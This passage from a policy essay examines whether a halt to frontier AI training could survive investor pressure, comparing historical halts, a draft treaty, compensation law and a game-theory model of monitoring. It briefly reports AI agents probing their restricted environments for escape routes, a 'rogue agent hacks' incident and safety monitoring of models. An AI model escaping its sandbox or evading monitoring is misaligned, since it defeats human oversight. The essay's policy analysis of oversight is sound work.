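The company also didn't publish an account of where the computing went, but some of it probably went to security and safety work. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI had shifted resources toward safety. OpenAI wrote that it had stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It then checked each kind of work before letting it resume, and it moved safety and alignment research to the newly secured systems first. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s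 safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported that the new monitoring needs about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors, and that OpenAI said it would not bill customers for it.

Customers could have used any spare machines. Osmonbekov (2026) reported on September 11 that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan because demand for Astra was straining its systems, even though its available computing had grown 9.5-fold since 2023. OpenAI has not said whether it reassigned research machines to serve customers during the pause that followed.

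OpenAI announced that pause on September 25 and resumed training on October 1. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) dates the start to September 20, the day of the incident that prompted the pause. The pause covered training, evaluation and any internal use of the newest models with software tools, while ChatGPT kept running. *Beijing Business Today* (北京商报) reported that OpenAI would not restart the training run in which the latest incident occurred. OpenAI planned a new run with more work on alignment, so it gave up whatever computing it had already done for the old one. A company strongly influenced by the sunk cost bias would have been reluctant to do that.

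OpenAI had said it would resume training when it was confident of its additional safeguards. On September 28, it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It resumed three days later. It had tested its defenses by having teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws they found, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The public learned of the resumption on October 23, about three weeks after it happened. On October 22, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research had described several weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified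 the fixes.

The clearest sign of financial pressure is a remark from Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who wrote on November 30 that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI," according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarizes their argument that a developer holding back alone can lose ground to competitors. Their complaint was about rivals, and they could have made it even if OpenAI had owed nothing to its landlords and lenders.

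The cost of unused machines was small by OpenAI's standards. OpenAI expected to spend $30 billion on research computing in 2026, which works out to about $490 million for the six days from the announcement, or about $900 million for the 11 days from September 20. The actual waste was probably lower, because the pause covered only its most capable models.

Anthropic also paused, disclosing around the start of September that it had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Both companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, which gave them a reason to avoid long delays but also a reason to avoid another embarrassing incident. No public evidence shows that investors asked either company to resume.

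### The deepwater drilling moratorium of 2010

On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and started a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. On May 28, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered a six-month halt to drilling in water deeper than 500 feet. The order idled 33 rigs, but wells already producing oil could continue.

A deepwater rig could rent for as much as $500,000 a day. At that rate, the 33 rigs idled by the order would have earned about $16.5 million a day, or $3 billion over six months. A federal report that September estimated that the moratorium would do less damage, reducing drilling companies' spending by about $1.8 billion and temporarily eliminating 8,000 to 12,000 Gulf Coast jobs. Many rig owners kept their crews and used the time for maintenance.

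Oil companies rented most of these rigs, so they and the rig owners disagreed about who should bear the loss. Anadarko, an oil company, declared force majeure in June, claiming that the government's order excused it from its rental contracts. Some rig owners looked for work elsewhere, and Diamond Offshore sent one of its rigs to Egypt in July, but most rigs stayed in the Gulf.

The companies that lost business fought the order in court and in Congress. Hornbeck Offshore, which ran supply ships for the rigs, sued in early June. On June 22, in *Hornbeck Offshore Services v. Salazar*, Judge Martin Feldman blocked the moratorium because the government hadn't adequately explained why one accident justified stopping every deepwater rig. The ruling didn't put the rigs back to work. On July 12, Salazar issued a new order that covered rigs based on their type of drilling equipment instead of water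 depth, and it was due to expire on November 30.

Louisiana's politicians, whose state depended on the industry, also pressed for an end. Senator Mary Landrieu, a Democrat, blocked President Obama's nominee for budget director in September to force a change. On October 12, Salazar lifted the moratorium, seven weeks ahead of schedule and about four and a half months after it began.

Officials had a safety reason to let drilling resume. The damaged well had been permanently sealed since September, and the Interior Department had just issued stricter rules on well design, the valves that stop a blowout and safety management. Michael Bromwich, who led the offshore regulator, had held public meetings on the risks and recommended that drilling resume under those rules. The timing also fits a political explanation, because the midterm elections were three weeks away. Officials may have finished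 the rules sooner because of the pressure, but the public record doesn't establish whether they did.

Drilling didn't resume in October anyway. Each company first had to show that it could contain a blowout in deep water, and for months none could satisfy the regulator. Landrieu kept blocking the nominee until mid-November because permits weren't being issued. The regulator approved the first one on February 28, 2011, allowing Noble Energy to finish a well it had started before the spill. Most of the affected drilling therefore stopped for at least nine months, longer than the original order had required.

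The oil companies had meanwhile spent money on meeting the new requirement. In July 2010, ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell pledged $1 billion for equipment that could capture oil from a deepwater blowout. They had a strong financial reason to resume drilling, and building the equipment was the surest way to do it.

### The Boeing 737 MAX grounding

Two crashes of Boeing's new 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Regulators around the world then grounded the plane. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did so on March 13, 2019, later than most others.

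Airlines had 387 of Boeing's 737 MAX planes in service when regulators grounded the model. Boeing kept building about 42 more a month because it expected the grounding to end soon and didn't want to lose its suppliers and trained workers. When it stopped production in January 2020, it had about 400 finished planes that it couldn't deliver. If airlines normally paid around $50 million per plane, roughly half the list price, the nearly 800 idle planes were worth about $40 billion. Boeing increased the cost of the grounding by continuing to build, and AI companies could likewise increase the cost of a training halt if they kept adding chips during it.

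In January 2020, Boeing estimated that the grounding of the 737 MAX would cost it more than $18 billion. About $8.3 billion of that was compensation for its airline customers, and most of the rest came from slower and interrupted production. Airlines lost sales during a busy period for air travel, and Boeing's suppliers laid off workers.

Boeing pressed for an early return mostly by announcing dates. At first, it expected a software fix within weeks. In November 2019, it said it hoped the FAA would approve the plane by the end of the year. The following month, FAA Administrator Steve Dickson called in Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg. The FAA told Congress that Dickson considered the company's schedule unrealistic and was concerned that its public statements appeared designed to rush the agency. Boeing announced the production stop four days after the meeting and dismissed Muilenburg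 a week later.

The FAA lifted the grounding on November 18, 2020, after 20 months. Boeing had to change the flight control software that had pushed both planes' noses down, alter some wiring and fund a new training program for pilots. Dickson, a former airline pilot, flew the plane himself before approving it. European regulators waited until January 2021, and Chinese airlines didn't carry passengers on the plane again until January 2023. Boeing therefore couldn't return the plane to service worldwide by persuading one government.

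The pandemic makes the last eight months of the grounding hard to interpret. Air travel collapsed in March 2020, so airlines had little use for more planes and less reason to complain. But the first year is a fair test, because the plane stayed grounded even though demand was strong and Boeing was losing billions of dollars.

The FAA had two reasons to be patient that officials overseeing an AI halt might lack. It had let the MAX keep flying after the first crash, so a third crash would have been disastrous for the agency as well as for Boeing. Boeing could also pay for the delay. It arranged more than $13 billion in bank loans in early 2020 and sold $25 billion of bonds that spring. A hyperscaler with other income would be in a similar position, but CoreWeave would struggle to borrow enough to cover 20 months without rental income.

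### Germany's exit from nuclear power

Germany reversed its decision to close its nuclear plants, restored it, compensated the owners and then briefly delayed the last closures.

In June 2000, Germany's government of Social Democrats and Greens agreed with the utilities to end nuclear power. Each reactor received a quota of electricity it could still produce, based on a working life of about 32 years, and companies could transfer quotas between plants. The agreement gave owners time to earn back their investment, and the last reactor was likely to close around 2021 or 2022.

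The utilities kept campaigning for longer reactor lives. Most of their 17 reactors had paid off their construction costs, and people in the industry often put the profit from such a reactor at about €1 million a day. At that rate, 12 more years for all 17 would be worth about €74 billion before tax. The owners' case, like that of the half-built factory's owner, therefore rested on future profits rather than sunk costs.

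In 2010, Germany's parliament extended the lives of the country's reactors by an average of 12 years, as their owners had wanted. Angela Merkel's new coalition had promised voters longer operation, and about 40 prominent Germans, many of them business leaders, had backed the policy in newspaper advertisements that August. In exchange for the extension, the government introduced a tax on nuclear fuel that took part of the owners' gain.

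The extension took effect in December 2010. In March 2011, a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, and within days Merkel ordered Germany's seven oldest reactors to shut down for three months. That summer, parliament permanently closed those seven and an eighth that was already offline, with a combined capacity of about 8.4 gigawatts. It set closing dates for the other nine, the last in December 2022. Germany's reactor safety experts had found in May that its plants were fairly robust. The government closed them anyway, because the public no longer accepted the risk.

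The owners went to court. In December 2016, the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the exit but ruled that the state owed them compensation for two kinds of loss: investments made during the few months when the extension was law, and electricity quotas they could no longer use. The utilities had sought about €19 billion. In 2021, the government agreed to pay €2.43 billion, including €1.43 billion to the Swedish company Vattenfall and €880 million to RWE. Vattenfall also dropped a separate claim in international arbitration.

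The owners complied in 2011 because the law required it. That money came ten years after the closures, so it can't explain their compliance. The ruling is still relevant to an AI halt, since the court protected investors who had relied on a promise from the state. Owners of data centers that a government had encouraged might make a similar argument, although American law would treat it differently.

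The plan changed once more in 2022, when Germany was short of gas after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Chancellor Olaf Scholz ordered the last three reactors to stay available until April 15, 2023, three and a half months past their closing date, because of fears of power shortages. The utilities had shown little interest in a long extension because they had already planned for closure and were running out of fuel and staff. The reactors closed on the new date.

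The last reactor therefore closed within about two years of the date the 2000 agreement implied, despite the owners' temporary success. An AI halt could follow a similar path if investors persuaded a government to lift it and an accident then brought it back. But reactors stay in one place, and a state can easily see whether they are running. If developers used a few months without the halt to train a much more capable model, restoring the halt wouldn't undo that.

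### The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building more and larger battleships, partly in response to one another. In November 1921, US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes proposed that they stop. He offered to scrap 15 unfinished American battleships and battle cruisers, after the country had already spent more than $330 million on them.

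The three countries signed a treaty with France and Italy in February 1922. The treaty limited each navy's total tonnage and banned new battleships for ten years, with a few exceptions. The United States scrapped or sank 11 of its 15 unfinished ships, completed two and converted two into aircraft carriers.

Cost was a reason for this halt, not against it. The $330 million already spent could not be recovered, but stopping saved the money needed to complete the ships, crew them and build their successors. Governments were in debt from the war, and voters wanted lower taxes. AI developers would have a similar reason to welcome a shared halt, since it would spare them further spending. But investors in data centers expect a return, whereas the taxpayers who funded the battleships did not.

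Past spending did influence one part of the negotiations. Hughes wanted Japan to scrap the *Mutsu*, a new battleship that he counted as unfinished and the Japanese considered complete. Japanese citizens, including schoolchildren, had donated money toward the ship, and Japan refused to give it up. To keep the balance, the final treaty let the United States complete two battleships and Britain build two new ones, so it permitted more battleships than Hughes had proposed. Japan's refusal was not simply a mistake about sunk costs, because the ship was nearly finished and therefore worth more to Japan than one that shipbuilders had barely begun.

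Private shipyards lost work, and governments had to settle the contracts they canceled. Three American shipbuilders also paid a lobbyist, William Shearer, more than $50,000 for work connected with a 1927 naval conference in Geneva, where Britain, Japan and the United States failed to agree on limits for smaller warships. The payments became public when Shearer sued for more money, and the Senate investigated. Britain and the United States disagreed so strongly about cruisers that the conference would probably have failed even without him.

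The ban on new battleships lasted almost 15 years, longer than planned. Military rivalry ended it, and shipbuilders' losses played little part. In 1930, while the Depression was straining budgets, Britain, Japan and the United States extended the ban to the end of 1936. Many Japanese naval officers resented a limit that gave Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain or the United States. In December 1934, Japan announced that it would leave the treaty that imposed the ban, and the treaty expired two years later.

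### From battle cruisers to aircraft carriers

The treaty let each country convert two ships into large aircraft carriers instead of scrapping them. The stated purpose was "to effect economy."

In 1922, the US Navy estimated that a new carrier of the size it wanted would cost about $27.1 million, while converting a half-built battle cruiser would cost about $22.4 million. The Navy rightly left out the $6.7 million it had already spent on the hull, which made conversion $4.7 million cheaper. It converted two hulls into the *Lexington* and the *Saratoga*, which entered service in 1927. Each eventually cost more than $40 million, so the saving was less certain than it had looked.

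Japan also converted two large hulls, which became the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*. France converted one, and Britain rebuilt some of its existing lightly armored battle cruisers. The US Army later defended the coast with some of the guns made for the canceled American ships.

These conversions recovered only part of the investment. The United States gave up 13 battleship and battle cruiser hulls and turned two of them into carriers. It had a limited need for carriers, and the treaty also capped their total tonnage. AI chips would be much easier to reuse, but the value of converting them would also depend on demand for the permitted uses.

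The more worrying result was military. In 1922, most admirals saw carriers as helpers for the battleships, but twenty years later carriers were the most important ships in the Pacific war. The *Akagi* and *Kaga* helped attack Pearl Harbor in 1941. Navies would have developed carriers without the treaty, but the treaty gave them large, fast hulls at a discount and a reason to experiment. It also limited the size of cruisers but not their number, so the countries soon began competing to build those instead.

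A training halt could likewise move money and engineers into whatever it allowed. Developers with spare machines might run far more AI agents, or put more effort into robotics and into software that gets better results from existing models. Some of that work could be as dangerous as the next frontier model. The people who drafted the naval treaty didn't foresee which permitted ship would matter most, and the people who draft an AI halt might not foresee which permitted AI work will.

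Converting battle cruisers into carriers made the treaty harder to break because the Navy couldn't practically convert them back. Switching data centers to inference wouldn't protect a halt in the same way, since they could return to training almost at once.

### Who decided, what they tested and who paid

| Halt | Who could end it | Test for resuming | Payment to owners | Length against plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
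| OpenAI's pauses | OpenAI | OpenAI's confidence in its own safeguards | None | Two weeks, then 6 to 11 days depending on the start date, with no end date announced |
| Deepwater drilling | The Interior Department, subject to the courts | New safety rules, then proof for each permit | None from the government | 4.5 months instead of 6, but 9 months until the first permit |
| 737 MAX | Each country's aviation regulator | An approved fix and new pilot training | None from governments, though Boeing paid airlines | 20 months, when Boeing first expected weeks |
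| German nuclear power | Parliament | None | €2.43 billion, ten years later | The last closures came 3.5 months late |
| Battleship building | Five governments | None | Governments owned the ships and settled with shipyards | Almost 15 years instead of 10 |

OpenAI controlled its own pauses, and they were by far the shortest. We would expect this if the pressure argument were right, but it is weak evidence because OpenAI may just have had a problem it could fix in two weeks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down."

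The FAA resisted financial pressure best. It didn't own any of the planes, it had clear legal authority, and officials would have taken much of the blame for another crash. German politicians granted the utilities' wishes in 2010 but reversed the decision in 2011, when voters were more frightened. Elected officials may therefore be easier for owners to persuade than a specialist regulator, but they can turn against the owners just as fast.

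When a halt came with a test for resuming, owners could usefully spend their money on passing it. Boeing redesigned its software, and the oil companies built equipment to contain a blowout. Germany's utilities had no test they could pass, so they could resume only if the law changed. A test also protected officials from accusations of giving in, because they could point to what had changed.

Such a test would be harder to write for AI. Investigators knew which software had contributed to the MAX crashes and could check whether Boeing had fixed it. An AI developer would have to show that a model more capable than any yet built would behave safely. OpenAI acknowledges that safety cases for AI would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new behavior. If the test were vague, companies with idle machines could more easily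 argue that they had passed it.

Compensation explains little about how long these halts lasted. The 737 MAX stayed grounded although no government compensated Boeing, and Germany paid its utilities too late to affect the closures. These cases don't show whether promising compensation in advance would weaken the opposition to a halt.

### How much five cases can prove

These five halts are not a random sample. They are well known partly because they lasted long enough to attract attention, and a search for famous halts will miss many that officials abandoned quietly or never dared to begin. Even if the five were a random sample, and money had ended none of them early, it could still end as many as 45% of all such halts. (At a rate of 45%, five halts in a row would escape about 5% of the time.)

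The sums at stake were also much smaller in most cases. Boeing's estimated loss of more than $18 billion was about a fortieth of what Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to invest in 2026. The $330 million that the United States had spent on its unfinished warships was about 0.4% of the American economy at the time, compared with about 2% for one year of AI investment today. Some successful bans put even less money at stake. CFCs, a group of refrigerant gases, provided only about 2% of the revenue of DuPont, their largest maker, before the Montreal Protocol restricted them in 1987.

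With more money at stake, owners of AI hardware would press harder to end a halt, and they would have less time because the hardware has a shorter life. An airliner can fly for 25 years, so a 20-month grounding used up about 7% of its life. A halt of the same length would use up a third of the life of a chip that lasts five years.

People had also seen the harm that most of these halts were meant to prevent. The drilling ban and the grounding followed widely reported deaths, and the Fukushima accident led Germany to close reactors that its own experts considered sound. OpenAI's pauses also followed real incidents, though much less serious ones. A government that halted frontier training to prevent a disaster that hadn't yet happened would find it harder to justify the owners' losses, particularly after a year or two in which nothing went wrong.

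## Can a halt be designed to withstand the pressure?

A government could design a halt that kept most lenders and many data center owners solvent. The simplest way is to let data centers keep growing for inference, but the extra chips would make the halt quicker to break. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted in November 2025 shows how hard it is to keep these businesses solvent while also making the halt hard to break quickly, since it has detailed rules for training and chips but very few about money.

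### What the draft treaty would permit

The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. Developers could carry out runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations only with approved methods and written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. Models that existed before the treaty would stay in use, but developers could add no more than 10²³ operations of further training to them.

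These limits are low. Training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about five times the maximum compute, and a one-gigawatt campus could perform 10²⁴ operations in about an hour. Even the protein model ESM3 was roughly at the limit, so a larger successor would need an exemption. The treaty's technical body could grant exemptions for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other work it considered safe.

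Because large data centers could break the limit so quickly, inspectors would have to watch the chips all the time. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

### What it offers owners, lenders and chipmakers

Owners would keep their chips. Large data centers could stay where they are, in private hands, and keep selling inference. Smaller clusters would move into monitored buildings, and their owners would use them remotely. Governments could also buy chips outright, though the draft sets no price for them. They could offer cheap electricity to owners who cooperated, but this would help only a little, since power is a small part of a data center's costs.

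Owners would face one serious new risk. If inspectors couldn't verify what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch those chips off until the inspectors could.

The draft has no terms for lenders, and its rules on chip transfers would make it harder for them to recover their money after a default. The technical body would need 14 days' notice of each transfer and would have to approve it. It would normally approve sales between member countries and refuse sales to anyone else, so a lender that seized chips would have fewer possible buyers.

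Chipmakers would do worst. The United States and China could jointly cap the number of AI chips made each year, and the treaty would restrict research into more efficient chips and better ways of making them. Nvidia might be left selling replacements for chips it had already designed.

### When US law requires compensation

Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States could gather chips into monitored facilities by using its power to take private property for public use. If the government took the chips themselves, the Fifth Amendment would require it to pay the owners fair compensation.

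The government usually doesn't have to compensate owners for a rule that only limits what they may do with their property. In most such cases, courts weigh the size of the loss, what the owner could reasonably have expected and the nature of the rule. In 1942, the government ordered many American gold mines to close so that their workers could produce metals needed for the war. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958) that the owners were not entitled to compensation. In 2002, it held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle owners to compensation.

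Compensation for lost contracts is even harder to win. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a company had a valuable contract to buy steel, but the government requisitioned the steelmaker's entire output during the First World War. The Supreme Court denied the company compensation. Chipmakers with canceled orders would be in a similar position.

The government would therefore probably not have to compensate owners if a halt let them sell inference. Owners would have a stronger claim to compensation if officials made them keep their chips off permanently. Congress could still choose to pay more than the Constitution requires.

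### Who would pay for relief

**Buying chips** would move the loss to taxpayers if the government were the buyer. A ban on all frontier research would have freed about 5.5 gigawatts of computing at the end of 2025. At $30 billion a gigawatt, the hardware would have cost about $165 billion new, and there is far more of it today. If companies expected the government to pay the original price, they would have less reason to stop building as a halt approached. The government could avoid this by covering only chips ordered before a set date and paying their current value.

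**Relief from debt payments** would cost taxpayers less, because lenders would wait longer to be repaid. The example campus earned $7 billion a year from permitted work but owed its lenders $8.8 billion a year at 15% interest. If the lenders temporarily accepted interest alone, the payments would fall to $5.3 billion a year, which the owner could afford. At 8% interest, they would fall from $6.9 billion to $2.8 billion.

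Lenders would be taking a risk, because after two years of interest-only payments the owner would still owe the full $24 billion it had borrowed for hardware that might by then be worth only about $20 billion. Many lenders might agree anyway, because they would get even less if they all seized and sold chips at once. Deferral suits a halt of a year or two, but in a halt lasting decades the chips would be worthless before the owner repaid the loan.

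A government can also impose a delay. In 1933, Minnesota let courts postpone the loss of homes and farms to mortgage lenders. The Supreme Court upheld the law 5–4 in *Home Building & Loan Association v. Blaisdell* (1934), partly because it was temporary and borrowers had to pay a reasonable rent in the meantime.

**Central-bank lending** could stop a panic from spreading but couldn't make a bad investment profitable. The Federal Reserve can lend outside the banking system in an emergency, with the Treasury's approval. Since 2010, the law has required such programs to be open to a broad group of borrowers and to exclude insolvent ones. The Federal Reserve could therefore lend to solvent investment funds that would otherwise have to sell data center bonds at whatever price they could get, but not to a neocloud that had lost its tenants and could no longer cover its debts.

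In 2020, the Federal Reserve offered to buy corporate bonds, mostly from companies with good credit ratings. Borrowing costs fell soon after the announcement, and the Fed bought only about $14 billion. Similar terms during a halt would help Meta and Alphabet much more than CoreWeave, which has a weaker credit rating. Taxpayers would bear the first losses if the Treasury backed the program, as it did in 2020.

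**Public use of failed data centers** would begin after the private owners had lost their money. In *After the AI Crash*, Ramzanali (2026) proposes that governments buy data centers cheaply from bankrupt neoclouds and financing vehicles and run them as a "public cloud." One option is to expand the National AI Research Resource, a pilot program that gives researchers access to computing. National laboratories could operate the machines. The proposal is meant for a financial crash, but governments could do the same in a halt. Taxpayers would pay $22 billion for the example campus at half its original cost, plus about $0.6 billion a year for electricity if it were used as heavily as before.

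Lenders would receive the sale price, and shareholders would probably get nothing. Fewer private owners would then have a reason to press for an end to the halt. Ramzanali warns governments against bidding up the price of these sites, because that would turn the purchase into a rescue of the lenders.

Ramzanali opposes bailouts of AI companies and thinks any relief should bring the public something in return, such as shares in the companies. But if the government owned shares while it controlled a halt, it would profit from ending the halt. The regulator that grounded the 737 MAX, by contrast, owned none of the planes.

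Governments could also reduce the number of savers at risk before a halt begins. AI Now Institute's *Institute Strong Firewalls That Avert Financial Risks* recommends keeping pension funds out of speculative securities tied to data centers, for example by requiring them to sell these holdings or disclose them in more detail. Opponents of a halt could then cite fewer pensioners who stood to lose money. Data center companies would have fewer lenders, however, and might have to pay more interest.

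### How growth for inference weakens a halt

None of these tools would be needed on a large scale if data centers kept growing and inference customers paid for them. Chipmakers would keep many of their orders, landlords could finish their buildings, and lenders would be repaid out of sales. But the compute overhang would grow. If a country's computing capacity tripled every year, a training run that would have taken 90 days at the start of a halt would take about 10 days two years later.

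Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, estimates how quickly this growth would undermine a pause between two rival countries. The model has four steps:

1. **The lead.** One country is six months ahead. If it stopped alone, the other would need 12 months to catch up, because 81% of the follower's progress at first comes from copying the leader, and there is less left to copy as the gap narrows.
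2. **The growth of computing.** Both countries then pause, but their computing doubles every six months. Research speed grows with the square root of computing, so it doubles every year. The later the follower breaks the pause in secret, the sooner it catches up.
3. **The temptation to cheat.** Each country values a shared pause at 2.5, an unanswered breach at 3.2 and an open race at 1.0. A cheat caught in time ends up in the open race. Cheating therefore stops paying once the chance of being caught in time, p, reaches 32%, where 3.2 × (1 − p) + 1.0 × p = 2.5.
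4. **The cost of monitoring.** If monitoring would detect a breach m times a month on average, the chance of catching it within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). Reaching 32% requires m = 0.383/w. Monitoring costs each country 27m, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from pausing instead of racing. So m can be at most 0.056, and w must be at least 6.9 months.

If research speeds are steady, the catch-up time in the first step is T = ln(1 + u)/δ, where δ is the share of the gap the follower closes each month by copying, and u is its initial copying speed divided by its own research speed. With u = 3.9 and δ = 13%, the follower takes 12 months to close a six-month lead.

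| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time, in months | Monitoring needed (m) | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring | Can the pause hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 | No |

In Gan's model, the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9. After that, a country would rather race than pay for enough monitoring to deter its rival. Gan wrote the model partly to test the five-year pause proposed by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

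The deadline moves a great deal with the assumptions:

| Change to the model | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Computing doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| The follower must do as much safety research as the leader | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The follower has as much computing as the leader | Never |

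The direction of these results is more reliable than the dates. Gan chose illustrative values for pausing, cheating and racing, with no evidence to set them. The model also treats being overtaken as a decisive loss, although in its simulation the leader still finishes first after restarting on schedule. The monitoring makes cheating a bad bet but doesn't prevent it, and a country that cheated would still succeed 68% of the time.

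Gan takes the growth of computing as given, so the model doesn't include investors. But in its main case computing doubles every six months, or quadruples every year, which is only a little faster than the 3.4-fold annual growth in inference capacity that Epoch AI estimated in May. A halt that let the inference business keep expanding at its recent pace would come close to that case.

Technical limits could reduce how much the chips used for inference add to the overhang. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe groups of perhaps 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The slow links could carry text answers but not the much larger volumes of data that chips exchange during a big training run. Owners would have to let inspectors in and would lose flexibility, though they could still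 sell inference. Someone breaking the halt would first have to rewire the data center, which inspectors might notice.

This approach needs only small changes to existing technology, but most of the other verification methods that Scher and Thiergart studied would take years to develop. Developers are getting better at training across slow connections, so the limits might have to tighten over time.

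### Capping new chips

A cap on chip production would protect the halt but hurt investors who were counting on growth. In Gan's equations, the catch-up time shrinks only because computing grows, so a complete freeze would remove the deadline. The cap in the treaty draft is optional and looser than a freeze, and would allow companies to replace old chips and expand modestly.

Even that would be a severe cut. The world's stock of AI computing roughly tripled in 2026, so chipmakers added about two units of computing for every unit that existed at the start of the year. If chips last five years, replacing a fifth of the resulting three units each year would take only 0.6 units, so production would have to fall by about 70%. If Nvidia's data center revenue fell by the same percentage from its latest quarterly level, it would drop by about $300 billion a year.

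Owners of finished data centers might come to support the cap. Without a large supply of new chips, inference customers would sooner fill the machines freed from research, and rents would recover. Lenders with claims on existing chips would benefit too. A cap could therefore divide investors, with chipmakers, builders and owners of half-finished sites against it and some neoclouds in favor.

The date of a freeze matters as much as its strictness. In early 2026, one run of the AI Futures Model, which forecasts AI progress, tested what would happen if computing power for training and experiments stopped growing while research continued. Without a freeze, the model forecast that an automated coder, a system that could take over the programming work of AI research, would arrive in 2030. Freezing computing power at the start of 2027 delayed that to 2039, while freezing it at the start of 2029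 delayed it only to March 2031.

A freeze leaves every existing chip in place, so researchers lose only the computing they would have gained later. That loss is very small at first and grows over the years. By 2029, companies would already have installed most of the computing that an automated coder requires in the model. Even the late freeze lengthened the modeled time from an automated coder to superintelligence from 1.3 years to about four.

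These dates depend on one forecaster's assumptions, and AI has advanced quickly since the run. If an automated coder will now arrive before 2030, a freeze in 2027 would achieve less than it does in the run.

### Rules for ending a halt

Investors also need to know when a halt will end and who will decide. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) reviewed nuclear, naval, biological and environmental treaties and found that none set conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Most had time limits or let countries withdraw.

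A **fixed end date** is the easiest rule to plan around. If a halt were certain to last five years, lenders would value today's chips on inference income alone, because most of those chips would be near the end of their lives by then. But a date set in advance can't reflect whether training has become safe. Finke points out that developers could spend the halt preparing to restart, and that everyone who wanted to influence the renewal decision would know when to do it. The example campus would earn $5 billion a year more with frontier training, so defeating a two-year extension would be worth $10 billion to its owner.

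**Safety conditions** match the purpose of a halt better, but no one can say when developers will meet them. Companies would have reason to pay for safety research, but also to lobby for an easy test and friendly judges. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions such as a research field with years of success in making AI safe and an established consensus that its methods work. People could still dispute whether either condition had been met.

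Even a precise test can mislead. Finke describes a test in which paid testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output. None succeeded in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the system to the public, several people did so within five days. A rule that ended the halt after a long enough period without accidents would have a different weakness, because someone who wanted the halt to continue could cause an accident on purpose.

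Finke recommends combining a time limit with safety conditions. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing it. If the member countries couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. This gives investors a date, but it also means that deadlock favors those who want to resume training. They would only have to prevent agreement on the conditions, and lobbyists in Washington have generally found it easier to block a change than to win one.

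The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, by contrast, has no end date, and the United States and China would both have to agree to relax it. Lobbyists could push for looser limits at its conferences every three years, but American investors who persuaded their own government would still need China's consent.

Chip owners could also try to persuade the United States to withdraw. It would have to give 12 months' notice and, in that time, hand over its large chip clusters or permanently disable them, so chip owners would gain nothing from a withdrawal that followed this rule. But a government determined to train new models might ignore the rule, just as North Korea kept developing nuclear weapons after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, despite sanctions.

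Finke proposes only four months' notice, because that is about how long the fastest frontier data center took to build. A country could then respond in time if a rival outside the agreement began building one. The shorter notice would also make withdrawal more useful to a neocloud with a large debt payment due within the year.

| Rule | What investors could predict | Where lobbying would concentrate |
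|---|---|---|
| Fixed end date | When training may resume, unless governments extend the halt | The decision on renewal |
| Safety conditions | What developers must achieve, but not when | The wording of the test and the choice of judges |
| Five years, then agreed conditions | When they will learn the conditions | Blocking an agreement before the deadline |
| No end date | That the halt will probably outlast their chips | Exemptions, reviews and withdrawal |

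**Staged entry** would give investors time to adjust before the limits took effect. Scher and colleagues outline four stages, in which the two governments first make joint declarations and track chips, then tell each other about large training runs, then negotiate limits and test ways to verify them, and finally enter the full treaty. A company that took the early stages seriously could cancel orders while it could still avoid most of the cost, and lenders could ask for safer terms.

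The same warning would give developers a reason to train larger models while they still could, and opponents could try to stop the process at each stage. Phasing in the halt slowly could also eliminate most of its benefit. In the AI Futures Model run, waiting two years to stop the growth of computing cut the delay from about nine years to about one.
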